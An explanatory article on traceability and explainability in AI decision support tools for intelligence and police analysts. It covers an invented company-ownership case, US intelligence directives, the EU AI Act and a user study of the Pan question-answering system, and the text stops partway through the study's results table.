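# Traceability of AI decision support systems and how analysts come to understand them

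## What an analyst has to check when an AI tool gives an answer

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations for a decision the person still makes. Banks use these systems to screen payments for fraud, and hospitals use them to warn of drug interactions. Analysts in intelligence agencies, police forces and security services also use them. An analyst's job is to turn scattered and often unreliable information into a judgment that somebody else will act on. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as a form of delegation. A policymaker cannot attend another country's foreign policy deliberations, so the policymaker relies on an intelligence service to gather the information and make sense of it. The resulting decisions can be serious, such as those about military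 activity, diplomatic responses and public safety measures in a national emergency (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, 2024).

An AI tool adds a second delegation, in which the analyst hands some of the searching, sorting or reading to software but is still responsible for the result.

Intelligence agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret, so public information about them is incomplete. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) uses open sources to describe three kinds of support. Cognitive automation takes over manual tasks such as transcribing audio, translating documents or matching faces. Filtering, flagging and triage narrow a large body of material to the items that deserve a person's attention. Behavioral analytics finds patterns in data about people or events and identifies deviations from them.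 Adoption has since advanced, and in March 2026 Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, was writing a policy framework and standards to speed it up further.

### A tool is a chain of components

An AI tool may show one box for the question and one answer beneath it. It usually produces that answer using several components, such as a search engine, a set of rules or a statistical model, each of which passes its output to the next.

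A classifier sorts items into categories. Developers give it examples that people have already labeled, such as satellite images marked "missile site" or "no missile site", and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with the labels. The classifier then gives each new image a score and flags the image if the score passes a cut-off. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a classifier from the University of Missouri that searched about 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster.

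A language model is trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. It builds an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the question and the text generated so far. A statement in the answer may be based on a document in the model's input or on patterns learned in training, or it may have no basis and only sound right. An analyst can't tell which from the wording. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

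Developers often use retrieval to tie the model to actual documents. A search component picks the documents that best match the question, and the software places them in the model's input along with the question. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report from the US think tank SCSP and its Australian partner, credits retrieval with better answers and fewer wrong inferences. But the software usually passes on only the top-ranked documents, so the rest never reach the model.

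Some models can also trigger actions through tool calls. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that the surrounding software treats as an instruction, for example to look up a company number in a register. The software performs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many such steps, choosing a tool, receiving the result and choosing again until it produces an answer. Two runs (complete executions, from request to output) of the same question can follow different steps and produce different answers.

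The explanation of how an AI tool reached its answer is different for each component in the chain. For the search engine, it is the search terms and the collection searched. For a classifier or ranking component, it is a score, the features that raised or lowered it, and a cut-off that a person chose. For an agent, it is a sequence of tool calls. For the language model, software can easily store the input text, but how the model got from that text to a particular sentence is a research problem. Traceability, roughly whether a person can follow an output back through all these steps, therefore depends on the whole chain and not only on the model.

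### An invented case: two firms

In this invented example, an analyst investigating possible sanctions evasion asks an AI tool whether two companies, Firm A and Firm B, are under common control. The tool finds 12 records in a company register. A ranking component orders them by how well they match the question, and the tool passes the top 5 to a language model. The model returns a short answer with four claims and five citations.

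| Claim in the answer | Cited record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. D is a director of Firm A | Record 1 | Firm A's current list of directors |
| 2. D is a director of Firm B | Record 2 | A three-year-old notice appointing D to Firm B's board |
| 3. The firms share a registered address | Records 3 and 4 | One address filing for each firm |
| 4. The firms are under common control | Record 5 | A two-year-old annual filing by Firm B that names D as a director and lists no shareholders |

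The software discarded the other seven records. One of them, ranked ninth, is a notice that D resigned from Firm B last year. The notice is short and mentions neither Firm A nor ownership, so it matched the question poorly.

Nothing in the AI tool's answer looks wrong. Every citation leads to a real record, the tone is even, and the conclusion is one the investigator partly expected.

### What analysts already answer for

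Analysts had to show how they reached a conclusion long before language models existed. The modern US rules go back to a 2004 intelligence reform act, which drew on the findings of the 9/11 commission (Belfer Center, 2024). The act made ODNI responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and politically independent, and that it uses all available sources and proper methods. ODNI turned this into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). According to its page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

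The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has five general standards, and the fifth contains nine "tradecraft" standards for the written product. Several apply directly to the two-firms answer. Analysts should identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, including completeness, possible deception and the age of the information. They should explain how uncertain a major judgment is and why. ODNI prescribes fixed terms for likelihood, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. An analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment is separate from the judgment's likelihood, and a product may not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

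ODNI also wants analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions, which are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and from judgments, which are conclusions drawn from the information and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it proves wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, acknowledge significant contrary information, and support every judgment with evidence and coherent reasoning. The invented answer falls short of these standards. It presents the assumption that D still sits on Firm B's board as information, and it makes a judgment of common control without giving a likelihood or considering alternatives.

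A companion directive, ICD 206, governs citations. Pangearesearch's *Show Your Work* explains that the directive calls for a numbered endnote for quotations and whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers how to cite classification models and generative AI.

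Human analysts do not leave a full record either. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed, and argues that well-designed AI tools could record each of these steps. It would be unfair to hold software to a standard of openness that people have not always met. The difference is that a colleague can ask the human author, who did the work and can give an account of it, though an imperfect one.

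ICD 203 covers AI only by implication, under "methodologies". ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), introduced explicit rules in January 2025. Under the directive, staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the AI's recommendations or findings. AI must be auditable and, where relevant, designed so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206. Agencies must maintain data traceability across AI inputs and outputs, though only "to the maximum extent practicable". Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

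It is unclear how much of ICD 505 will survive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of AI, requires agencies to revise their policies to match, and rescinds an earlier memorandum, NSM-25, together with "associated guidance". ICD 505 takes its minimum risk management practices from NSM-25. Its clauses on accountability, human review and traceability do not depend on NSM-25, but the new memorandum does not specify whether ICD 505 counts as associated guidance. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but it does not require traceability by name. The closest it comes is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it.

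However, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported in May 2026, would write the analytic standards into law. It would require most products that combine several kinds of intelligence to include a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, and any change from earlier judgments. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt.

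These rules are American, and ICD 203 does not cover purely law enforcement information, so police analysts work under other rules. Responsibility seems to be divided in much the same way in Britain. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the body producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of any AI method used in it, and that analysts must take the method's limitations into account in their conclusions.

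### Data, steps, inference and omissions

An analyst has to check four things in an AI tool's answer: the data the tool used, the steps it took, the inference it drew, and the information it did not consult. All four checks are necessary because an answer can pass three of them and still be wrong.

To check the data, an analyst opens the five cited records and checks whether they exist, concern the right firms, and contain what the answer attributes to them. In this example they do, except that record 2, which shows D joining Firm B's board, is three years old, while claim 2 is in the present tense. A reviewer who checks only whether the record mentions D will accept the claim without noticing that it may be out of date.

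The answer does not show the steps that produced it, so the reviewer needs a record of the run: the search terms, the 12 results in order, the cut-off at five, and the text sent to the model. The reviewer can then ask whether the search covered a former name of Firm B, or whether the software merged two people with the same name. In the invented case, a reviewer would find no malfunction, because every component worked as its developers intended. The problem was the cut-off, an ordinary design choice.

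Even if claims 1 to 3 were all true and up to date, claim 4 would not follow. A shared address may belong to an accountant or a company-formation agent with hundreds of clients, and one person can sit on the boards of unrelated firms. Control usually depends on who holds the shares or the votes, and none of the five records covers that. Adding the resignation notice to the model's input would correct claim 2, but the information about control would still be missing. The senior British officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied seem to have made a similar distinction. Without a robust assurance process, they generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine what caused them.

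Omissions are the hardest to check because nothing on the page shows them. SCSP observes that analysts who collate evidence by hand are also liable to miss a key item, including one that conflicts with the central argument, and sees AI as a remedy because it can hold more material at once. That may well be right on average. But an analyst who sets a document aside has normally at least glanced at it, whereas the tool in the two-firms case selected the material before the analyst received anything.

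How hard an omission is to find depends on where it happened. The tool found the resignation notice but dropped it, so if the software kept the list of 12, the analyst can find the notice by opening the other seven, which takes a few minutes. A filing that the search missed because a clerk misspelled D's name is harder to find, because it is not on the list and only a different search will turn it up. It is harder still to notice the omission of a foreign register that names the parent company of Firm B but was never connected to the tool. The log of the run may be complete and accurate and still contain no trace of that register, so the analyst has to know from another source which registers the tool covers.

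## How traceability differs from explainability

The tool in the two-firms case gave its answer with no account of how it got there. Its developers could have made it more traceable by storing a list of all 12 search results, which would lead an analyst to the discarded resignation notice. They could have made it more explainable by adding a short paragraph of reasons for the conclusion. The paragraph would expose the weak argument for common control, but it would not lead the analyst to the notice. Developers can supply either the list or the paragraph without the other.

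Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) distinguish traceability from explainability more sharply than most in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 84 publications on self-driving cars, a field in which investigators may have to establish after an accident why a car acted as it did. They call a system traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain of its decision process from input to output. They call it explainable if it also outputs an explanation, which should communicate the reasoning intelligibly but may not match the causal chain that produced the decision. For example, a car could brake because of a shadow but display a message that it braked for a pedestrian.

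Kuznietsov and colleagues also define justifiability as the ability to explain why an output was good without explaining how the system computed it. Analysts already work this way, since a reader can weigh the evidence and reasoning that ICD 203 requires without knowing how the idea occurred to the author. A tool's written reasons can be useful in the same way, even if the model reached its answer differently. But the analyst has to treat them as an argument to test, because they are poor evidence of what the software did.

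Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition of traceability, if read strictly, excludes almost every AI tool that analysts now use. A neural network, the kind of model behind language models and most image classifiers, turns input into output through millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers. Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that any system relying on such a "black box" is untraceable. They add that a system made only of readable parts can also be untraceable if it is large enough. This test is too blunt for analysts' tools, because a tool that stores all 12 records and a tool that stores nothing would both fail. In the same review, they note that engineers can trace errors more easily in cars built from separate modules than in cars where one network does nearly everything, which makes sense only if traceability comes in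 degrees.

It is more practical to define traceability as a matter of degree. A system is traceable to the extent that a person can follow how it produced an output, from the inputs through each step. A person may be able to follow the steps between components but not the computation inside a particular component. A system is explainable if its output comes with reasons a person can understand, or if someone can supply such reasons afterwards.

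### What counts as traceability

Engineers used the word "traceability" long before the current debate about AI, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) collects several of their definitions. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software development, traceability is the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. A technical report on managing software versions defines it as the degree to which each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. In computer security, the US standards agency NIST uses the term for tracing an action to the person or organization behind it. These definitions all cover more than keeping a log, and writers on AI disagree about how much of that wider meaning to retain.

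The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, take the narrowest view of traceability, treating it as documentation. They call on developers to document the data (including how they gathered and labeled it), the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, traceability, auditing and open communication about what the system can do may have to replace the explanation.

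Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) give a similar definition in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. They define traceability as the ability to find the origin of something, such as the factors that contributed to an algorithm's decision, and they expect it to depend on logs. The Commission places traceability and explainability side by side under transparency, while Beaudouin and colleagues make explainability a part of transparency, which in turn contributes to traceability. They think this difference matters only as a sign that nobody has settled the vocabulary. But it also means an analyst can't tell from the word "traceable" in a product description whether a tool keeps logs, gives reasons or does both.

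An advantage of the documentation view is that an inspector can check whether the record of the search exists. Developers can keep such a record for even the most opaque model. But a document helps only the people who can get it and understand it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, points out that complete documentation of an AI system does not guarantee that interested people will see it, and that an organization's disclosures may omit relevant details from its internal documents (CDT, 2024). For example, an agency could keep a full log of the two-firms search on a server that the analyst has no permission to read.

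Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability much more broadly. Kroll compared how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term, derived software requirements from them, and looked for tools that could meet each requirement. On his account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it, and for what purpose, so that people can understand both its mechanical operation and the decisions that explain its behavior.

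A log can show that the software passed on five records and dropped seven, but only a design document or a conversation with the developer can show why the cut-off was five and whether anyone had tested it on questions about ownership. The log would help the analyst correct one answer, but the analyst might learn from the design history that every question about company control has the same weakness.

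Related research extends the trace across organizations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, describes Singh, Cobbe and Norval's work on "decision provenance". They argue that accountability requires exposing how data flows between connected systems and the organizations that run them, and that inspecting the model alone is too narrow. In the two-firms case, one body maintains the company register, a vendor may run the search, and another company may supply the language model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* contrasts decision provenance with studies of whether users understand why the software recommended an item to them. Those studies measure users' perceptions, and a user can be satisfied with an explanation without knowing where the underlying information came from.

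*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a German white paper by the defense sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the applied research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies the broad view to military decision support. It includes traceability as one of its ethical principles, meaning that a user must be able to understand both the result and the process that led to it. Because such systems often have several layers, such as a neural network whose output goes to a set of rules, users need to understand each layer and how the layers combine. The principle extends to designers and developers, and it covers monitoring, auditing and logging, so that someone can establish who is responsible for a wrong decision.

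This is closer to what an analyst needs, but it is much harder to test than whether a log exists, because whether a process is understandable depends on the reader's training and the time available. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB call the combination of layers "highly challenging" and expect explanation methods to help only up to a point. They suggest that explaining results and checking their plausibility are important steps. These steps are sensible, but they bring back the problem Kuznietsov and colleagues identified, that a plausible explanation of a result may not describe the process. A developer could appear to meet a demand that the process be understandable by convincingly explaining the result.

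Records of how a system was built can also be less informative than they look. Azarang describes an automated pipeline that tested an AI system and approved it for release. The pipeline kept 14 records of evidence, but the field that should have identified the tested version was empty in all of them. The only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases, so nobody could use the records to show that the released system was the one that had passed the tests. The cause was a wiring mistake in the pipeline, which the team fixed within a week.

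Azarang then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for building and running software, including 27 for AI models and agents. He found none that records a fingerprint of the full configuration by default, which includes the model version, its instructions, its tools, and its retrieval and other settings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, so any change to the content changes the code. On 16 of the 27 AI platforms, the default was a fixed version number, which is weaker because the content can change while the number stays the same. If an analyst asks about Firm A and Firm B again after six months and gets a different answer, they could compare the fingerprints from both dates to check whether the tool had changed.

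Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, treat traceability and comprehensibility as one dimension. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defense, banking, aviation and government, mostly about AI in software development. They define traceability as whether people can reconstruct and understand a system's decisions, and comprehensibility as whether anyone still understands what the whole system does as AI-generated parts accumulate. They combine the two because both depend on an organization's ability to know what the system does and explain it.

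The interviews give some support for this. A banking engineer complained about staff copying AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. The head of a national digital platform described a "loss of architectural visibility" that made faults hard to find. This loss of visibility can grow even when each decision is well logged, so a definition limited to single outputs would not cover it.

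The merged definition is less useful for comparing tools. Bosch and colleagues divide the dimension into five levels:

| Level | What people can reconstruct |
|---|---|
| 1. Opaque | Nothing; nobody can reconstruct the AI's decisions |
| 2. Post-hoc | Explanations are available on request, but the organization does not systematically keep them |
| 3. Logged | The software automatically records decisions, and people can search the records |
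| 4. Linked | The records connect to requirements, design constraints and policies |
| 5. End-to-end | People can trace decisions at every level of detail and still understand the whole system |

A tool with complete logs belongs at level 3 whether it gives good explanations or none, so the scale can't distinguish between two tools that an analyst would experience very differently. Bosch and colleagues present the levels as descriptions, not as steps toward a goal, and note that nobody they interviewed had reached level 5.

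One of their interviewees questions whether people need to follow the process at all. His company's software schedules airline crews. Airlines have relied on such optimization programs for decades without being able to see inside them, and he suggests they keep measuring the outcomes. That works when feedback is quick. He finds AI most valuable in handling live disruptions, where the results are known within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning. Intelligence analysts often wait years to learn whether a judgment was right, and sometimes never find out, so they have more reason than airlines to examine the process.

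### Four combinations of logs and reasons

Traces (stored records of a run) and reasons are separate, so a tool can have both, only one, or neither. The examples below are invented.

| | Output comes with understandable reasons | Output comes without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Software keeps a full trace | A payment screening program logs the payment, the sanctions list it checked and the rule that matched. The rule is the reason. | A neural network that looks for missile sites logs each image, the model version, the score and the cut-off. Nobody can explain why one hillside scored 0.93. |
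| Software keeps no trace | A chatbot gives three fluent reasons why two firms are under common control, but stores no searches, results or inputs. | A vendor's program returns a risk score for a traveler, with no log and no reasons. |

The missile-site classifier is not traceable by the strict definition of Kuznietsov and colleagues, because the causal chain can't be followed through the network. The graded definition places it in the top row and also shows where the trace stops. A reviewer can confirm that the software scored the right image with the right version of the model, run the image again, and use a few thousand logged scores to work out how often the classifier is wrong. The reviewer can't establish whether the network responded to the launch pads or to a pattern of access roads that was common in the training images.

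The chatbot leaves the analyst in nearly the opposite position. The analyst can test the three reasons as an argument, and may see that a shared address proves little. But nothing shows whether the chatbot read the register, used an old copy or produced the reasons after reaching the answer. The analyst can still search the register and write up what it contains, but then the evidence comes from that search and the chatbot has supplied only a lead. The traveler's risk score does not supply even a lead, because it gives the analyst no claim to check.

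A system can be both traceable and explainable and still produce a wrong output. The payment program, for example, may have applied a clear rule to last month's sanctions list instead of the current one. A system with both properties can also become harder to explain as it grows. Beaudouin and colleagues recall the expert systems of earlier decades, which ran on handwritten rules. These rules became so complex that users could no longer easily follow them, and researchers had to develop explanation methods even though the software could be read line by line.

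Many tools combine these cases. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a defense surveillance architect who keeps fixed data separate from the language model that interprets it. He can accept some variation in the model's wording as long as the underlying facts are correct. In such a design, an analyst could trace a ship's recorded position exactly, but the sentence describing its behavior would come from the model, which nobody can fully trace.

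How much of a trace a person can use also depends on the task. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of every part of the decision process. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognized the cyclist, and the full record would overwhelm her. An analyst often has both tasks. While working through a few hundred alerts in a morning, the analyst, like the driver, needs a short, timely reason. When one of those alerts becomes the basis for a judgment in a finished report, the analyst has to investigate how the tool produced it.

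### Requirements in law and military policy

The European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses traceability and explainability in several articles. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists eight areas of use in which systems can qualify, including law enforcement and migration.

Article 12 concerns traceability and requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor operation. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the required events depend on the system's purpose, so it is debatable whether a tool like the one in the two-firms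 case would have to keep the seven records it discarded.

Articles 13 and 14 are about whether the people who use the system can understand it. Article 13 requires the system to operate transparently enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits, how to collect and interpret its logs and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it automatically, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

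Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. They can ask the organization for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organization could give that account without knowing why a neural network produced a particular score. None of the four articles requires anyone to follow the causal chain inside the model.

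Most of this is not yet binding. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they will apply to the eight listed areas from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the law as applying in part, with full effect in 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, so its date is less clear, but it may have little practical effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

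The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system did take effect in August 2026, according to Mills. This notice provides neither a trace nor a reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. She had previously argued that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and she thinks the EU has only gained time.

The act also exempts systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, so it probably does not cover the systems an intelligence analyst uses, though it may cover those of a police analyst. A police tool that only searches a company register might not count as high-risk, because the act makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people.

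The EU has binding law, but most governments elsewhere have relied on principles. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, groups explainability with disclosure and calls for plain information about data sources "where feasible and useful". The OECD places traceability under a separate principle on accountability.

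Military principles divide the terms differently again. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB summarize the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Explainability is not among them, but the traceability principle partly overlaps with it. That principle calls for an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This is close to Kroll's account. In their white paper, Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB write that "technical experts" need this understanding, a phrase from an earlier draft of the principles. The adopted text refers to "relevant personnel", which could include the analyst who uses the tool.

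NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines explainability and traceability in a single principle, which the alliance kept when it revised the strategy in 2024. The principle calls for AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, but it does not specify what a log must contain or who must be able to follow it. The white paper also cites principles that Taddeo and colleagues developed for the British defense laboratory DSTL. These principles call for traceability throughout development and deployment so that people can identify ethical breaches and establish who was responsible.

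The White House's 2026 memorandum does not name traceability, so it is unclear how much the US principles of 2020 still matter. For analysts in US intelligence agencies, the most specific requirement is still the data traceability clause in ICD 505. This clause covers traceability in the documentation sense and would not by itself require an agency to find out why a model drew a particular conclusion.

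## How analysts learn what a tool does and what it leaves out

Neither the EU's AI Act nor ODNI's directive on AI explains how an analyst comes to understand a tool well enough to challenge it. Psychologists who study experienced people at work have a partial answer, which researchers from DSTL and several universities used to design a question-answering tool for criminal investigations. They then tested the tool with working analysts.

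### How analysts make sense of results

In 2006, Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the data-frame theory of sensemaking. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* describes it as the theory most widely taken up by researchers who study decisions in natural settings. A frame is a working explanation, such as a story about who did what, that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. According to *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Gary Klein's website, people make sense of events by fitting data into a frame and a frame around the data.

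In the two-firms case, the analyst's frame is that D controls both companies. A record of D on both boards extends the frame. The resignation notice would give the analyst reason to question it, and a shareholder list naming somebody else might lead the analyst to replace it. Each of these steps depends on knowing what a result can and can't show. An analyst who believes the tool has checked for resignations will treat finding none as support for the frame.

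Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people decide under time pressure with imperfect information. They recognize a situation as a familiar type, and that recognition has four parts: plausible goals, relevant cues, expectancies (what should happen if they have read the situation correctly) and typical actions. One police analyst, recalling a kidnapping, described searching every database for the victim's name. The name was the cue, and the search was the action. The goal was to find out whom the victim had been with, and the analyst thought police might have stopped him in a car with other people.

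Expectancies are useful because a failed one signals that something may be wrong. If an analyst expects a link between two people and the tool returns none, the analyst may have misread the case, or the tool may not have searched the right data. An analyst who searches by hand usually has some idea which is more likely.

That knowledge comes with practice. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2021) reports interviews with six experienced British defense intelligence analysts about a memorable task. One said that nobody can research everything, and that confidence in having done enough comes over time. Another stressed recording caveats and assumptions so that colleagues could challenge them later. The analysts had built their expertise by reading reports, talking to peers and having others question their conclusions. Hepenstal and colleagues want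 AI tools to support this expertise without obstructing its development. A search tool could easily obstruct it, because analysts who no longer work through the databases themselves have fewer chances to learn what each one tends to miss.

### How a hidden limit distorts an inference

*Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an analyst who asks whether Person A and Person B are linked and gets the reply "No link found." The reply could mean that the two people have no connection, that the database contains none, or that the software looked only for direct links and found none. The analyst's next step depends on which of these is true.

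Probability theory shows how much the difference matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when an AI agent should stop searching records and ask a person instead. The same reasoning applies to an analyst. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the records contain a link, and let *a* be the probability that the search would find the link if it were there. After one search that finds nothing, the probability that the records contain a link is:

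*p*(1 − *a*) / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *a*)]

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a link exists and assumes the search would catch 90% of links. An empty result lowers the probability of a link to about 9%, so the analyst could reasonably move on. If the search follows only short paths and would catch just 30% of links, the correct probability is about 41%, and the analyst has learned very little. The analyst can reason soundly and still reach a wrong conclusion by misjudging what share of links the search would catch.

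Repeating the search can make the mistake worse. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, so every failure is new evidence. A second empty result would then lower the analyst's 9% to about 1%. But a fixed limit excludes the same records every time, so repeating the identical search adds no information and the correct figure stays at 41%.

### What a tool should reveal about itself

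A widely used answer comes from research on military robots. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, people perceive the elements around them, comprehend what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The transparency model has three matching levels of information about an automated system:

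| Level | What the operator learns | In the two-firms case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic information | The system's current state, goals and proposed actions | The tool is searching one company register for records on both firms |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it chose those actions, and the constraints it worked under | It ranks records by how well they match the question and passes on only five |
| 3. Projection | Likely outcomes, chance of failure and uncertainty | Short notices, such as resignations, may not reach the language model |

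People normally have to perceive and comprehend a situation before they can predict how it will develop, but Chen and colleagues treat their three levels as separate kinds of information that an operator may not always need together. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable system should trust it less.

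### Pan, a tool built from analysts' questions

Pan is an experimental system that answers typed questions about the people, phones, vehicles and organizations in an investigation. Its designers began by interviewing four analysts, three from policing and one from defense intelligence, about an investigation each remembered well. From these accounts, they inferred 658 specific questions the analysts had needed to answer. For example, when one analyst described a witness who saw a vulnerable man bundled into a car, the designers inferred that the analyst had needed to know who lived at the address and whether that person had a recorded vulnerability.

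They then broke each question down using the recognition-primed decision model. The table shows the result for the question "Has [victim name] been reported in any activity?"

| Part of the model | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Cues | Takes the victim's name and the word "activity" from the question |
| Goal | Gives a confirmation |
| Expectancy | Assumes that the name and the pattern exist in the data |
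| Action | Searches for items directly connected to the name |

Each entry corresponds to a module of code that writes or processes a database query. Many questions needed the same modules, so the designers used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that groups objects by the attributes they share. It produced ten complete combinations of modules. The designers then trained a text classifier to match a new question to one of the ten. It chose correctly for over 99% of the questions set aside for testing, but these came from the same four interviews, and other analysts may phrase their questions differently.

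When an analyst asks "who is linked to IDMOB3?" (a mobile phone), Pan identifies the phone in the question, selects and runs a combination of modules, and returns a short answer with a network diagram of the supporting data. The answer names Susan Leech as the phone's owner. Clicking a lightbulb icon opens a description of each module and its limits. The analyst can then see that "linked" meant directly linked, so a partner living at Leech's address would not appear.

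This works because each description belongs to a specific piece of code, so the designers did not need a second program to infer why Pan had given an answer. The description explains the search well but not the classifier, which seems to have suited the analysts. Hepenstal and colleagues showed four other analysts, each with more than ten years of operational experience, mock answers with and without a sentence about the search method. The analysts wanted to know the methods, the constraints and what the process had left out. None asked how the classifier worked, beyond wanting to know how to phrase questions. The mock answers also included a confidence score of 0.92 for the match between question and combination. The analysts found it confusing, and one took it as a rating of the data, so the designers left such scores out of Pan.

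Pan can also change with use. When analysts confirm that a combination answered their question, or build a new one, the classifier retrains. The same question may therefore trigger a different search a month later, and a description that an analyst remembers may no longer apply.

### The experiment: who owns this phone?

In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) tested whether the descriptions helped. They recruited ten British analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, all with at least three years in a role involving network analysis, and paired those with similar backgrounds. All ten could see Pan's answers and the network diagram, but only one analyst in each pair could also see the descriptions of goals and constraints.

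The scenario was fictional but based on a real investigation. A phone labeled IDMOB1 had sent the text "I'll buy the gun" to a phone owned by Dan Govey, a criminal linked to an organized crime group called DGX Bodywork. The analysts had to hypothesize who owned IDMOB1. The evidence was inconclusive, but the researchers expected analysts to consider Paul Richards the most likely owner because he was connected to both the phone and the group.

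Pan's searches had three levels of complexity. The simplest found direct associations, such as the vehicles a person owns. A question about what was "connected" to a person triggered a search for the shortest path between two items, up to three links long. The most complex search looked for similar people or things, using patterns and grouping rules that varied with the input.

The sessions took place by video call during the pandemic. A researcher shared the screen and operated Pan while the analyst spoke each request aloud. The team transcribed the sessions and coded the analysts' remarks as showing understanding or misunderstanding of the system or of the scenario. They also counted "meaningful delays", defined as gaps of more than three minutes between questions. They converted the counts to rates per ten minutes and compared the groups with one-tailed t-tests, using the usual significance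 threshold of 0.05.

| Hypothesis: analysts with the descriptions would show | p-value | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| H1. More understanding of the system | 0.042 | Yes |
| H2. Less misunderstanding of the system | 0.005 | Yes |
| H3. Fewer meaningful delays | 0.009 | Yes |
| H4. More understanding of the scenario | 0.485 | No |
| H5. Less misunderstanding of the scenario | 0.364 | No |

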